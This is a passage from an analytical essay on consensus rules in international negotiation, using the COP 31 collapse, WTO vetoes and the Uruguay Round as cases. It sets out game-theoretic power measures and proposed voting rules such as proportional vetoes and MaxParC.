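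COP 31 was due to end on Friday 20 November. The next day, threats of a walkout led Turkey and Australia to arrange a hurried meeting between the EU and Saudi Arabia, which failed. Chatterjee and Kung (2026), in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, give the fullest account of that night. They write for Third World Network, a campaign group critical of rich countries, and rely heavily on unnamed negotiators. By their account, the EU and some of the poorest countries and island states told the presidency that they would reject any outcome without the fossil-fuel roadmap, and the EU said that 130 countries wanted it. Groups together representing more than a hundred developing countries did not support it, and several of these groups said that nobody had consulted them for two days.

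Governments received the final texts in the early hours of Sunday. When the plenary took them up, 44 hours after the scheduled close, Ireland's climate minister, Darragh O'Brien, speaking for the EU, refused to endorse a decision that "does not even mention fossil fuels". Norway and the United Kingdom also rejected it. So did the Marshall Islands, Vanuatu, Belize and Panama, according to Prothom Alo's *COP31 fails to agree climate deal in chaotic finale*. The conference president, Murat Kurum of Turkey, recognised that there was no consensus and declared that the conference had not adopted the decisions. McFarlane and Hobson (2026), in *COP31 climate talks break down as EU and others reject deal*, called it the first such failure since Copenhagen.

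Chatterjee and Kung report that many developing countries had been ready to accept the pact despite its weakness on finance. Saudi Arabia, speaking for the Arab Group, defended the text because it kept "all solutions on the table". The News International's *COP31 Climate Talks* (2026) reports that China's vice-minister Li Gao regretted that developing countries had lost important commitments.

O'Brien said that oil states had "hijacked" the summit, while Chatterjee and Kung blame the EU. Both sides used their veto power. Saudi Arabia and its allies kept out a strong text by threatening to veto it, and the EU and its allies then vetoed the weak one. Each side could refuse a deal because the Dubai agreement would stay in force without one. The EU feared that weaker language on fossil fuels would undermine that agreement, and the oil producers did not want stronger language.

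Countries that cared most about money had less reason to be content with the status quo. The provisions they wanted were in the same package, so they lost them in a dispute mostly about something else. More would have been lost under the old Polish rule, which let one objection cancel a whole session's work. In Antalya, governments still adopted decisions on many separate items, including help for workers in declining industries and for countries struck by climate disasters, although Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) describes these decisions as fairly limited.

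### Needing consensus to change consensus

Panama's letter also demanded that governments be able to decide by simple majority when consensus is impossible. It threatened to object to any decision that kept the current rules, according to La Nación's *Panamá amenaza con bloqueo en la COP31*. A small country has few ways other than threatening a veto to force larger ones to discuss the voting rules, though using that threat to demand an end to vetoes may look inconsistent.

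After the collapse, Bowen said that "you also need consensus to change consensus" (National Herald's *COP31 deadlock renews calls to reform UN climate summit decision-making*). That is true of rule 42, but the parties could instead add a voting rule to the convention itself, which three quarters of them can amend. Papua New Guinea and Mexico proposed this in 2011. If all 197 member states voted, the amendment would need 148 votes.

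But the amendment would apply only to governments that ratified it. Saudi Arabia could decline to ratify it and keep its veto under the old rule, while other governments accepted majority decisions. The proposal never attracted enough support, and governments have not discussed it since 2018. The bargain that failed in 1995 would also be difficult to strike now. Developing countries have enough votes to win on climate finance, so donors that want a vote on fossil fuels would have to accept that they might be outvoted on finance.

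Simon Stiell, who heads the UNFCCC secretariat, defended consensus by pointing to the 2015 Paris Agreement, which he said had helped reduce the warming projected for the end of the century from almost 5°C to 2.6°C. Cheaper solar panels and batteries must explain part of that improvement, and nobody knows what a majority would have adopted in Paris. The French president of the conference also adopted the agreement without letting Nicaragua speak, so Paris is evidence for consensus as presidents practise it, which can include ignoring some countries.

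Stiell conceded that the system had fallen short in Antalya and called for outside advice on reform. On 3 December 2026 he announced changes to the secretariat's own work, described in Reuters' *UN Climate Body Unveils Reforms After COP31 Talks Collapse*. The secretariat will advise presidencies more closely, help each conference build on the last and look for obstacles throughout the year. These changes might prevent another final night on which whole groups of countries wait to see a text. They may also give officials more influence over what reaches the plenary, as the drafting of the Millennium Development Goals did.

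The changes leave every government's veto in place, although Stiell promised to support requests for "further evolution of the process". Decision-making was already on the agenda in Antalya, but governments failed to agree on the item and, under draft rule 16, postponed it to the next session.

### What a vote might have changed

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, has a fallback that the climate talks lack. If its members can't reach consensus on faster cuts to a chemical it already controls, two thirds of those voting can impose the cuts. Since an amendment agreed in 1990, the two thirds must include majorities of both the developing countries and the other countries voting. The decision binds every member, including those that voted against it.

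Members have tightened the controls many times without ever needing to vote. One likely reason is that a government that expects to lose a vote does better to settle for a concession first. Similarly, in the 2012 climate talks, governments could not agree on who should chair a new negotiating group. Nozipho Mxakato-Diseko, a South African ambassador, threatened to call a vote, and they agreed on co-chairs without one.

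Even with a fallback vote, some disputes last for years. In 2009 some members of the Montreal Protocol proposed to control hydrofluorocarbons, refrigerants that barely harm the ozone layer but strongly warm the climate. Adding a new group of chemicals requires an amendment, which binds only the governments that ratify it, so outvoting the opponents would have achieved little. Members did not agree until 2016, and the deal gave India, Saudi Arabia and eight other countries later deadlines. The protocol also had advantages besides the fallback vote. Relatively few companies made the original chemicals, substitutes were available for most uses, and a fund paid for much of the change in poorer countries. Its success is therefore weak evidence of what a voting rule would do for fossil fuels.

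It is also unclear who would have won a vote in Antalya. The table shows hypothetical votes by all 197 states. The second column uses the EU's claim of 130 supporters for the roadmap, and the third uses Chatterjee and Kung's account, in which 101 states opposed it. The last column counts only the 33 states that news reports named as rejecting the pact: the EU's 27 members, the United Kingdom, Norway, the Marshall Islands, Panama, Vanuatu and Belize.

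| Rule | Roadmap, 130 in favour | Roadmap, 96 in favour | Antalya Pact, 164 in favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Two thirds (132 votes) | Fails by two votes | Fails | Passes |
| Simple majority (99 votes) | Passes | Fails | Passes |

The figures for the roadmap are claims by interested parties. Chatterjee and Kung count whole negotiating groups, whose members do not all think alike, and some governments would surely have abstained. With two abstentions among the opponents, 130 votes would have been enough for two thirds. The figure for the pact is also uncertain, because some of its critics may have stayed quiet once they saw others would block it. Still, its opponents would have needed 66 votes to stop it under a two-thirds rule, twice the number in the table.

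The text that Panama rejected might well have passed under the simple-majority rule that Panama wants. But Turkey and Australia removed the mention of fossil fuels from the draft to avoid a veto. If a majority had been enough, they could have kept it in and put that version to the vote, and the outcome would have depended largely on which text came first.

Whichever text had won, it would probably have had only a modest effect on what governments do. Under the Paris Agreement each country sets its own emissions target, and a cover decision is mainly a political signal. Governments sent the signal about fossil fuels in Dubai in 2023, with Saudi Arabia's consent, and the world's carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels still rose in 2024 and 2025. Emissions might have risen faster without the signal, but repeating it by vote over Saudi Arabia's objection seems unlikely to have done more.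 A vote would also have raised the question of whether outvoted governments comply.

Governments can also act without everyone's agreement. By Carbon Brief's count, around 80 signed a separate pledge in Antalya to reach the 35% share for electricity that was in the rejected pact. Such a pledge works for countries that want to electrify anyway, but it helps much less with adaptation funding, because it raises no money from donors that don't sign.

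## How unequal power works behind equal vetoes

In Antalya every government had the same right to object, but the EU and Saudi Arabia risked less by using it than countries that were waiting for climate money. Similarly, in world trade talks, a few large members set most of the terms for decades, although any member could object.

### Equal power on paper

In 1954 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley and the economist Martin Shubik proposed a measure of the power that a voting rule gives each member. Suppose members vote for a proposal one at a time until one of them casts the last vote it needs to pass. A member's Shapley-Shubik index is the share of all possible voting orders in which that member casts that vote.

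Under the unanimity rule, the last vote is always the decisive one, and every member is equally likely to cast it. In a body of 166 members, such as the WTO, each would have a power index of 1/166, or about 0.006, so the United States would have as much power as Vanuatu.

In the UN Security Council, by contrast, a resolution needs nine of the 15 votes and, if we ignore abstentions, the support of all five permanent members. An elected member casts the decisive vote only if it comes ninth, after the five permanent members and exactly three of the other nine elected ones. There are 84 ways to pick those three, so the chance is 84 × 8! × 6! / 15!, or about 0.002. (8! means 8 × 7 × … × 1, the number of ways to order eight members.) Each permanent member has an index of about 0.196, roughly 105 times as much. Kuziemko and Werker (2006) cite these figures in *How Much Is a Seat on the Security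 Council Worth?* as a reason to think that nobody would bother to bribe an elected member.

The index describes only the voting rule. It treats every voting order as equally likely, so it leaves out alliances, money and what happens to members that refuse to agree. If outcomes under unanimity favour the strong, factors like these must be the reason.

### What each side gets without a deal

John Nash published the standard model of two-sided bargaining in 1950. Suppose two parties can divide 100 if they agree, and either can refuse. If the talks fail, the stronger party can get 40 and the weaker party 10. These amounts are their outside options.

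Nash looked for a division that meets four conditions. The parties leave nothing on the table. Parties in identical positions get the same. The units in which each party measures its gains make no difference, and neither does removing possible deals that the parties would not have chosen anyway. He proved that only one division qualifies, the one with the highest product of the two parties' gains over their outside options. If the stronger party gets *x*, that product is

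(*x* − 40) × (100 − *x* − 10),

which is highest when *x* is 65. The stronger party therefore gets 65 and the weaker one 35. Agreement creates 50 more than the two could get separately, and each receives half of this on top of its outside option.

| Stronger party's outside option | Weaker party's outside option | Division |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 10 | 65 and 35 |
| 60 | 10 | 75 and 25 |
| 40 | 0 | 70 and 30 |

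The stronger party can improve its share without changing the voting rule, either by finding better alternatives for itself, as in the second row, or by making failure to agree worse for the other side, as in the third.

Later game theorists showed that this result doesn't cover every kind of outside option. If the stronger party can get its 40 only by walking out, and an even split would give it 50, its threat to leave isn't credible. In laboratory experiments published in 1989, the economist Ken Binmore and colleagues found that players tended to ignore such outside options. Nash's answer fits better when talks might collapse against both sides' wishes, or when each side keeps receiving its 40 or 10 while they disagree. Trade talks are closer to the second case, because the old rules stay in force while governments negotiate.

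### How the Uruguay Round ended

*In the Shadow of Law or Power* (2002), a study by the American law professor Richard Steinberg, examines how consensus worked under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the 1947 agreement that the WTO replaced. Steinberg, who had worked for the US government's trade negotiator, distinguishes law-based from power-based bargaining. In law-based bargaining, governments rely on their rights under the rules. Any of them can refuse a deal that would leave it worse off, so the results are Pareto improvements and the gains are roughly balanced. In power-based bargaining, strong governments use advantages outside the rules, such as control over access to a large market. The results are lopsided and may leave some members worse off, even though nobody objects.

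Steinberg found that governments launched rounds of trade talks through law-based bargaining and closed them through power-based bargaining. This makes sense because launching a round commits governments to little more than talking, while closing one creates binding law. In between, the United States and the European Communities (EC), the forerunner of the EU, dominated the agenda. *The Decline of Global Trade Negotiations* (Steinberg, 2009) reports that from the mid-1970s the two usually consulted each other first, then often brought in Canada and Japan, and the four presented their decisions to everyone else as settled.

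The United States and the European Community (EC) drew their influence from the size of their markets. The United States produced about 65% of GATT members' combined economic output in the early years. By 1973 its share had fallen below 40%, while the EC's had passed 20%, so the two needed each other. According to the 2002 study, they kept the consensus rule partly because it gave them information about what other governments wanted and let them honour the principle that all states are equal. Steinberg calls this combination of formal equality and unequal power "organized hypocrisy".

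Developing countries did fairly well under the old GATT arrangement. Its most-favoured-nation rule required each member to offer all the others its lowest tariffs, so poor countries benefited when rich ones cut tariffs for each other. Most poor countries could also keep their own markets closed.

The Uruguay Round, which began in 1986, extended GATT trade talks to services, patents and investment. Many developing countries kept a low profile in these negotiations or stayed out altogether. Raghavan (1990) reported in *U.S., EEC Pressure Tactics to Force Third World Conform* that some of their diplomats said privately they would not sign the results. GATT's rules seemed to allow this, because an amendment bound only the governments that accepted it.

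The United States and the EC tried to remove that choice. In October 1990 they were circulating papers that proposed a single package, which each government would have to accept almost in full. The EC suggested in its paper that if too few governments accepted, the package's supporters could reconsider the idea of leaving GATT and founding a new one, and use the idea "as a leverage". According to Steinberg, the two settled in 1991 on what they called "the power play". They would withdraw from the 1947 agreement, which would end their duty to give its members their lowest tariffs. They would then sign a new agreement with the same content, but offer its benefits only to countries that accepted the whole package. Governments signed the package in 1994, and the WTO opened the following year.

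Suppose the old agreement is worth 50 to a small country, the new package 40, and exclusion from the American and European markets 10. The country will refuse the package as long as the old agreement remains available. Once the two largest members leave, it has to choose between 40 and 10, so it signs. It ends up 10 worse off even though it kept its veto throughout, because the veto let it block decisions within GATT but could not stop other members from leaving.

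The EC's paper is good evidence of intent, because it predates the event and Raghavan described it before he knew how the round would end. It is harder to show that developing countries lost overall. The package also included a promise to phase out quotas on their clothing exports and a stronger way for them to bring legal cases against large members. Nobody can observe how the round would have ended without the threat. The plan also depended on the two largest markets having similar goals, which has not always been the case since.

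By 2009 Steinberg thought the EC and the United States could not repeat it. The EC had signed separate trade agreements covering about 40 countries, and the United States had signed them with 15. These partners would keep their market access under those agreements even if the EC and the United States left the WTO. Developing countries had also learned to combine several demands into one common position, which they had used to block a range of American and European proposals. This also made it harder to split a coalition by offering one member a concession on a single issue.

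### India stands alone

If the ability to hold out depends on size and alternatives, a large developing country should be able to resist almost everyone. India did so on 28 March 2026, when it blocked the addition of an investment agreement to the WTO's rulebook. The pact would require governments to clarify their rules for investors and simplify their procedures, but it would not open markets or let investors sue governments. China had promoted it for years, and 128 members had formally asked the conference to add it. The WTO's treaty allows such additions "exclusively by consensus", so the supporters could not call a vote.

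India's trade minister, Piyush Goyal, argued that the agreement would undermine the WTO's founding principles and that members should first agree on safeguards for pacts that only some of them join. Kanth reports that Cameroon, the host, and Mozambique, speaking for the African governments, pleaded with India to give way.

India used to have allies. In 2003 China and Brazil helped it get investment dropped from an earlier round of trade talks, according to *The political economy of an investment facilitation for development agreement in Brazil, India and China*. India, Turkey and South Africa later blocked the new agreement together. IISD's *The World Trade Organization Investment Facilitation Agreement in the Run-Up to the 14th Ministerial Conference* counts a dozen formal requests by the agreement's supporters in two years while the three were blocking it. South Africa announced in December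 2025 that it would stop objecting, and Turkey followed during the March conference.

India could keep blocking the pact because it had little to lose from failure. It had not joined the pact, so it was not counting on the benefits. It was also securing access to large markets through other agreements. In January it had finished negotiating a trade agreement with the EU that covered 99.5% of its exports there by value. By November it hoped to sign that agreement within weeks and described an interim deal with the United States as close, according to Asianet Newsable's *India Targets December 2026 for Historic Free Trade Agreement with EU* (2026). Lowy Institute's *What is India's game at the WTO?* (2026) suggests that India may also have wanted leverage in other disputes, which would have made its veto more valuable to it than the pact's contents alone would indicate.

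Standing alone still had drawbacks for India. Sauvant and Aggarwal (2026) argue in *Impasse at the WTO on investment facilitation* that the refusal could make investors doubt India's reforms at home. By June the agreement had 131 backers, accounting for more than 75% of world imports, so its rules might become the standard even if India objected. At a WTO review of India's trade policy in August, Canada criticised India's position on such pacts, and Gambia and Costa Rica asked it to drop its objection.

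On 16 September, days after hosting a summit with China and other large emerging economies, India submitted a paper proposing principles for admitting agreements among some members. Trade β Blog's *India proposes guardrails for plurilaterals* (2026) reports that experts disagreed about whether this was a real concession. Batra (2026), in *Brics and beyond*, sees it as closer to a restatement of India's earlier position. Pressure may have changed India's tone, although Goyal had already hinted at such a compromise in March. India's paper left the veto in place, and members must still turn its principles into safeguards. In late October the reform talks were aiming for some result at a conference in 2028, according to Trade β Blog's *WTO REFORM* (2026).

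The case supports part of Steinberg's account. India maintained an objection that two smaller economies gave up, and its size and other trade deals probably helped it do so. But China, the EU and Japan all wanted the agreement and could not impose it. India could block the agreement but could get little of what it wanted in return, so its power was narrower than that of the United States and the EC in 1991.

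A veto is also weaker when the others can go ahead without permission. Supporters of a separate pact on digital trade, which had 72 signatories by September, have tried to start it under interim arrangements while its legal status is disputed. Trade β Blog's *US, Brazil join India, Pakistan in querying WTO status of e-commerce deal* (2026) reports that India, Pakistan, the United States and Brazil questioned this.

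The United States has also maintained vetoes alone, including its long refusal to let the WTO fill vacancies on its appeals court. From December 2002 to August 2003, it held up a waiver that would help poor countries without drug factories import cheap copies of patented medicines. *Decision Making in the World Trade Organization* notes that no member asked for a vote, although the treaty seemed to allow one and some described the issue as a matter of life or death for thousands of Africans. The same article argues that only large, robust members can withstand such isolation for long. Negotiators know this, so they draft texts to suit the members least likely to back down.

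### Paying for votes

Small states often depend on large ones for aid, which gives the large ones a quieter way to influence them. Kuziemko and Werker looked for signs of this in American aid to developing countries from 1946 to 2001. When a country joined the Security Council as an elected member, its aid from the United States rose by 59% on average. For a country receiving the sample average of about $26 million a year, in 1996 dollars, that would be about $16 million more.

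Aid might rise because a seat draws attention to a country's needs, or because a country that is becoming more influential wins both a seat and more aid. To test these explanations, Kuziemko and Werker sorted the years by how often The New York Times mentioned the Council. A seat brought essentially no extra aid in the quietest years, but aid rose by nearly 170% in the busiest, when votes mattered most. The increase began in the year a country won election and largely disappeared once its term ended, whereas the effects of publicity or growing influence should have lasted longer.

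UN aid rose by about 53% in the busiest years, mainly through the children's agency UNICEF, over which the United States had long had influence. The estimates are imprecise, and the 59% figure is only weakly statistically significant. Aid records also can't show whether the money changed anyone's vote. But the timing is hard to explain unless somebody thought the votes were worth paying for, even though each has an index of only 0.002. They may have seemed worth it partly because a resolution needs the support of at least four elected members even when all five permanent members back it.

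Powerful states can use punishment as well as reward to influence votes. After Yemen refused to support the use of force against Iraq in the first Gulf War, the United States cut aid to Yemen, even though the resolution had passed.

Under consensus, a government that wants a proposal to pass has to satisfy or frighten only the members that would otherwise object. A poor country that relies on aid will usually settle for less than a rich one, for the same reason that the weaker party in Nash's example settles for 35. People outside the negotiations need never learn that the poor country had an objection.

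### When silence counts as agreement

Reports of India's refusal differ on how much support the agreement had. Kanth says around 130 members supported adding it, while Geneva Watch (2026), a newsletter on trade talks, reports that 165 of 166 did. The difference is roughly the three dozen members that had neither joined the agreement nor objected to it. Under consensus, these members count the same as the agreement's keenest supporters, but some may have been glad that India objected for them.

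The German sociologist Andreas Diekmann analysed this kind of situation in 1985 as the volunteer's dilemma. Suppose *n* members all dislike a proposal. Each would gain *v* if somebody blocked it, but whoever objects pays a cost *c*, perhaps in lost aid or goodwill. A member that objects pays *c* for certain. A member that stays quiet loses *v* only if all the others stay quiet too. If the members can't coordinate and all behave alike, they will object just often enough to make the two choices equally attractive. The chance that nobody objects is then

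(*c* / *v*)^(*n* / (*n* − 1)).

The table shows how often a proposal that every member dislikes would pass by consensus.

| Members, all of whom dislike the proposal | Objecting costs half of what blocking is worth | Objecting costs 80% of what blocking is worth |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | 64% |
| 10 | 46% | 78% |
| 100 | 50% | 80% |

Adding opponents makes the proposal more likely to pass, because each one has more reason to hope that somebody else will object. The higher penalty for objecting in the last column has an even larger effect, and small, dependent states are most likely to face it.

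Real governments talk to each other, and they can leave the objection to whichever of them can best withstand the consequences. That may be part of why South Africa and Turkey gave way. They could please the agreement's supporters at little risk, because India was going to block it anyway. If so, their retreat is weaker evidence about their ability to resist than it first seems.

Groups can also reach a false consensus without any pressure. In 1974 the American management scholar Jerry Harvey described how four members of his family drove through the Texas heat to a mediocre meal in Abilene. They discovered afterwards that none of them had wanted to go, and that each had agreed because the others seemed keen. Diplomats with written instructions are less likely to make this mistake.

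Consensus appealed to the WTO partly because it counts silence as agreement. When members voted by post on Ecuador's entry in 1995, few ballots came back and many were late. After that, they handled such decisions by consensus. According to *Decision Making in the World Trade Organization*, the WTO does not apply its quorum of half the membership to consensus decisions, so most members can be absent.

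### Elites that nobody chose

Members can draft the text together before a meeting without holding any office. The American feminist Jo Freeman described how such informal influence arises in *The Tyranny of Structurelessness*, an essay from 1970 that Jacobin reprinted in 2019. Many women's liberation groups at the time rejected formal leaders and rules because they wanted everyone to be equal. Freeman argued that such groups develop a structure anyway. Friends talk between meetings, settle things among themselves and listen mostly to each other. They need not be conspiring, and may not realise how much influence they have. But the other members can't vote them out, because the friends officially hold no power.

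Freeman concluded that structurelessness becomes "a way of masking power", and that the people who benefit from it are usually its strongest advocates. She recommended explicit rules about who decides what. These would not abolish the informal network, but they would make it harder for the network to control everything and would give other members some way to challenge it. According to the introduction to a 1984 pamphlet edition of *The tyranny of structurelessness*, the feminist writer Cathy Levine saw Freeman's proposal as a return to the stifling bureaucracy of older movements.

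Freeman's essay draws on her own experience and does not compare groups systematically. Its argument can still apply to the WTO, despite the WTO's hundreds of pages of rules, because the consensus rule covers only the last step, when the chair asks for objections. Much of the earlier bargaining takes place in small meetings, known as Green Room meetings after a conference room in Geneva, and no treaty specifies who has a right to attend. A government outside the room can still refuse the result, but by then the others have traded concessions, so it has to object to the whole bargain. This gives the governments in the room some control over what is proposed, even if every member may formally submit a text.

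### Weak compared with what?

Defenders of consensus can accept most of this and still prefer consensus to voting weighted by size. The original European Economic Community shows how badly a small member can fare under weighted voting. From 1958 to 1972 its six governments had 17 votes between them, and a proposal from the Commission, the Community's executive, needed 12 to pass by qualified majority.

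| Member | Votes | Index with weighted votes | Index under unanimity |
|---|---|---|---|
| France, West Germany, Italy (each) | 4 | 0.233 | 0.167 |
| Belgium, Netherlands (each) | 2 | 0.150 | 0.167 |
| Luxembourg | 1 | 0 | 0.167 |

In majority votes, Luxembourg's vote could never change the result. Each of the other governments had an even number of votes, so their total could never be exactly 11, one short of the number needed. On matters that required unanimity, Luxembourg could block all five of them. Even if it could seldom have kept up a veto by itself, the right to object gave the others a reason to ask what it wanted.

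*Decision Making in the World Trade Organization* calls consensus a partial substitute for weighted voting, because large members can maintain their objections more easily. It is only a partial substitute because a small state that faces ruin can refuse whatever the pressure, and a coalition of small states can do so more easily. Steinberg's evidence supports this, since developing countries blocked much of what the United States and the EC wanted after 1995.

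Consensus looks worse when compared with one vote per state. GATT's original rules provided for majority voting, but its members relied more and more on consensus as former colonies joined and became a majority. In 1993 the United States worked to make decisions harder to take in the future WTO because it feared developing countries would outvote it. Consensus therefore deprived the weaker members of a formal voting majority. That majority might have given them little power in practice, since the United States and the EC had just shown they were prepared to leave.

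A veto also helps only members that want to block a decision. The African governments that pleaded with India and the countries waiting for cheap medicines in 2003 wanted a decision, so the consensus rule worked against them. Developing countries made up 94 of the investment agreement's 131 backers.

Even so, the African, Caribbean and Pacific governments continue to defend consensus and criticise agreements among only some members, although two thirds of them have joined the investment agreement. Their position may be reasonable, although Trade β Blog's *Some thinking on WTO reform is not as joined up as it ought to be* (2026) finds it inconsistent. A small country can want the investment agreement and still want to keep the rule that let India block it, because the next proposal might threaten something vital to that country. It would probably struggle to keep up a veto alone, so it has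 good reason to negotiate as part of a bloc.

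## Voting rules that seek agreement and protect minorities

Small countries might give up their vetoes more readily if majority voting protected them in some other way. Majority voting doesn't protect the minority in the three-faction example, because the first faction can always outvote the other 45 people by voting together. Consensus would protect those 45 people, but it would also protect anyone who profits from the status quo.

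Seats in a parliament do not help a minority if the parliament votes by majority, because a party with 49% of the seats may still lose every vote. *Fair group decisions via non-deterministic proportional consensus* (Heitzig, Simmons and Constantino, 2024) cites Sri Lanka as a case where majority voting did great harm. Parties there competed for the votes of the Sinhalese majority at the expense of the Tamil minority, and a separatist war followed.

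Several less familiar voting rules try to give minorities some influence without letting them block every decision. Some only sort the options into acceptable and unacceptable, and others leave part of the decision to chance. They do not produce the complete ranking of options that Arrow's theorem assumes.

### A veto in proportion to numbers

In 1981 the French economist Hervé Moulin proposed that a group with a given share of the voters should be able to exclude the same share of the options. For example, 30% of the voters could rule out the 30% of options they consider worst. He showed that no rule can safely allow larger vetoes, because the voters together could sometimes exclude every option.

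Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026), in *Where Should Society Draw the Line?*, adapt this idea to the question of which options a society should accept at all. Each person ranks the options and says which ones they approve. A group of *s* people out of *n* blocks an option if

- no member of the group approves it, and
- the share of all options that every member prefers to it is greater than 1 − *s*/*n*.

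The options that no group blocks make up the disapproval veto core. There may be several, and somebody still has to choose among them.

Suppose the hundred people in the example approve only options they prefer to the status quo, Q. The 45 people in the two minorities disapprove of X1, and all of them prefer X2, B and Q to it. Those three options are 0.6 of the five available, which exceeds 1 − 0.45 = 0.55, so together the minorities block X1. Neither minority could block it alone. The second faction prefers the same three options to X1 but would need to prefer more than 0.7 of the options. The third prefers four, or 0.8, but would need more than 0.85.

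Dong and colleagues prove that the rule is equivalent to a game in which people use a limited number of tokens to veto options. Each of the hundred people gets one token, and removing an option takes 20. To be sure of something better than X1, the two minorities have to remove both X1 and X3, which the second faction likes even less. Together they have 45 tokens, enough for the 40 this takes. Alone, the second faction has only 30 of the 40 it would need, and the third has too few to remove even one option.

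The first faction alone can block X2 and X3, and all hundred people together block Q because everyone prefers B. Nobody disapproves of B, so only B remains. A rule that accepted every option with majority approval would also have accepted X1.

The proportional veto also limits the power of people who profit from existing rules. When Q was worth 65 to the third faction, its 15 members could use consensus to keep everyone at Q. Under the proportional veto, they cannot block B, because they would have to prefer 85% of the options to it and they prefer only two of the five, or 40%. The other 85 people can still block Q.

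But very small groups get little from this veto. A group with 1% of the voters can exclude an option only if the list contains more than a hundred options. The veto also depends on who writes the list. If the first faction adds a copy of X1 under another name, the minorities prefer three of the six options to X1, a fraction of 0.5, and X1 passes.

The rule also does not choose between B and C, the compromise that favours the first faction. Everyone approves both, so both remain, and whoever picks from the accepted options decides between them.

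### Weighting the veto by approval

The plain veto core can accept options that hardly anyone wants. Suppose ten people are choosing among eleven options. Each person ranks a different option last, they all rank the eleventh second to last, and each approves of all but their bottom two. Each person can block their last choice. This removes ten options, each approved by nine people. No group can block the eleventh, which nobody approves of, so it is the only one left.

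Adding opponents can make a blocked option pass. Suppose thirteen newcomers join the hundred people, approve only X3 and rank X1 second. Now 58 of the 113 people disapprove of X1. But the original 45 objectors make up less than 40% of the voters, too few to block it, and the newcomers do not object for the same reasons, so X1 passes.

To prevent this, Dong and colleagues propose the approval-weighted veto core. It replaces *n* in the second condition with *a*, the number of people who approve the option. A group then blocks an option if the share of options that all its members prefer to it is greater than 1 − *s*/*a*. An option that nobody approves fails automatically.

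With 55 people approving X1, either minority can now block it alone. The second faction needs more than about 0.45 (1 − 30/55) and has 0.6, while the third needs more than about 0.73 and has 0.8. The thirteen newcomers are no longer enough to get X1 through, and the first faction would have to add twelve copies of it to do so.

The approval-weighted rule also guarantees that every accepted option has the approval of at least half the voters. If more than half disapprove of an option, they outnumber those who approve it, so 1 − *s*/*a* is negative and they can block it regardless of their other views.

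The hardest case for a minority is when everyone else approves the option. Then *a* is *n* − *s*, and the minority can exclude a share *s*/(*n* − *s*) of the options. The table compares this with the plain rule and with doubling everyone's veto, which would also guarantee majority approval.

| Group's share of voters | Share of options it can exclude, plain rule | Approval-weighted rule | Doubled vetoes |
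|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 1.01% | 2% |
| 15% | 15% | 17.6% | 30% |
| 30% | 30% | 42.9% | 60% |
| 45% | 45% | 81.8% | 90% |

Doubling the vetoes gives tiny groups twice as much power to obstruct. The approval-weighted rule gives most of the increase to groups close to half, which is a sensible compromise for large minorities, but it gives tiny groups, such as one of 1%, almost no extra power.

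### How often the rules fail

Dong and colleagues tested the rules on five datasets. In one, people ranked four AI-written answers to each of a series of ethical questions and could flag answers as unacceptable. Three others covered political elections, priorities for kidney transplants, and dilemmas for driverless cars, and the fifth consisted of computer-generated votes. The table gives results for the four datasets based on real people's answers.

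| Dataset | Votes tested | Majority threshold accepted an option that a minority could veto under the plain rule | Plain veto core accepted an option that fewer than half approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI answers to ethical questions | 319 | 50 | 52 |
| Political elections | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| Kidney transplants | 60 | 37 | 60 |
| Driverless cars | 60 | 0 | 60 |

The majority threshold also failed to protect minorities in 115 of the 600 artificial votes. In the election data, typically only 4% of voters approved of the least popular option that the plain veto core accepted.

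The approval-weighted rule never failed in either way, but its mathematics guarantees that. More informatively, it accepted roughly as many options as the majority threshold did, so protecting minorities left the groups with nearly as much choice. The kidney and driverless-car tests each drew on a single survey, of 301 and 137 people respectively, so their 60 votes varied much less than votes from 60 separate groups would. Anyone who thinks 55% of voters should get their way would not count the second faction's loss as a failure.

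All these results assume that people vote truthfully, but they may have reason not to. With both B and C on the list, the 55 members of the first faction could pretend to disapprove of B and rank it last. They would then block B under either rule, leaving C as the only option. A rule that lets minorities protect themselves against a majority also gives the majority a veto, and nobody can check whether an objection is sincere.

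### Winning by lottery

A veto lets a minority block options, but it can't get the minority's own favourite adopted. Heitzig and colleagues use chance to give every group a share of the wins. The simplest method is to draw one ballot at random and adopt the option marked on it. X1 then has a 55% chance of winning, X2 30% and X3 15%. Over many decisions, each faction gets its way roughly in proportion to its size.

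Drawing a ballot at random gives people no reason to compromise, though. The lottery has an expected value of 61 to each member of the first faction, 35.5 to each of the second and 18 to each of the third. B is worth 80, 70 and 60 to them, which is much better for everyone. But a member of the first faction who writes B instead of X1 only moves 1% of the probability from an option worth 100 to one worth 80.

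The Nash Lottery, named after John Nash's solution to the bargaining problem, tries to find the compromise automatically. People rate each option from 0 to 100, and a computer chooses the winning probabilities that maximise

∑ᵢ ln(∑ₓ *r*ᵢₓ*p*ₓ),

where *r*ᵢₓ is person *i*'s rating of option *x* and *p*ₓ is that option's chance of winning. The inner sum is the person's expected rating. Adding the logarithms has the same effect as multiplying everyone's expected ratings together, so the computer avoids any lottery that leaves somebody with almost nothing. Heitzig and colleagues show that, within this family of formulas, only the logarithm gives each group power in proportion to its size.

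If the hundred people rate the options at their true values, B is certain to win, even when C is on the list. But the first faction can gain by exaggerating. If its members rate X1 at 100 and everything else at 0 while the others stay honest, X1 has about a 60% chance of winning and B about 40%, which raises the first faction's expected value from 80 to about 92. Heitzig and colleagues conjecture that strategic voters could still settle on the compromise, but they have not proved it for three unequal factions. People would also have to trust a calculation that nobody can do by hand, in which raising one option's rating can improve another's chances.

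### Approving on condition that others do

Heitzig and colleagues prefer a method of their own, Maximal Partial Consensus, or MaxParC. A rating here is a conditional promise. Someone who rates B at 20 agrees to approve it if fewer than 20% of all voters do not. A rating of 0 means they will never approve it, and 100 means they definitely will. The count has three steps:

1. For each option, sort the ballots from the lowest rating to the highest.
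2. Find the first ballot whose rating is higher than the percentage of ballots before it. That ballot and all later ones approve the option.
3. Draw a ballot at random. Of the options it approves, the one with the most approvals overall wins.

If everyone in the example rates their own favourite at 100 and the other factions' favourites at 0, the result depends on how they rate B.

| Ratings for B | People who approve B | Result | Expected value to a member of the first, second and third factions |
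|---|---|---|---|
| 10 from everyone | 100 | B for certain | 80, 70, 60 |
| 0 from the third faction, 10 from the others | 0 | X1 55%, X2 30%, X3 15% | 61, 35.5, 18 |
| 0 from the third faction, 20 from the others | 85 | B 85%, X3 15% | 68, 59.5, 66 |

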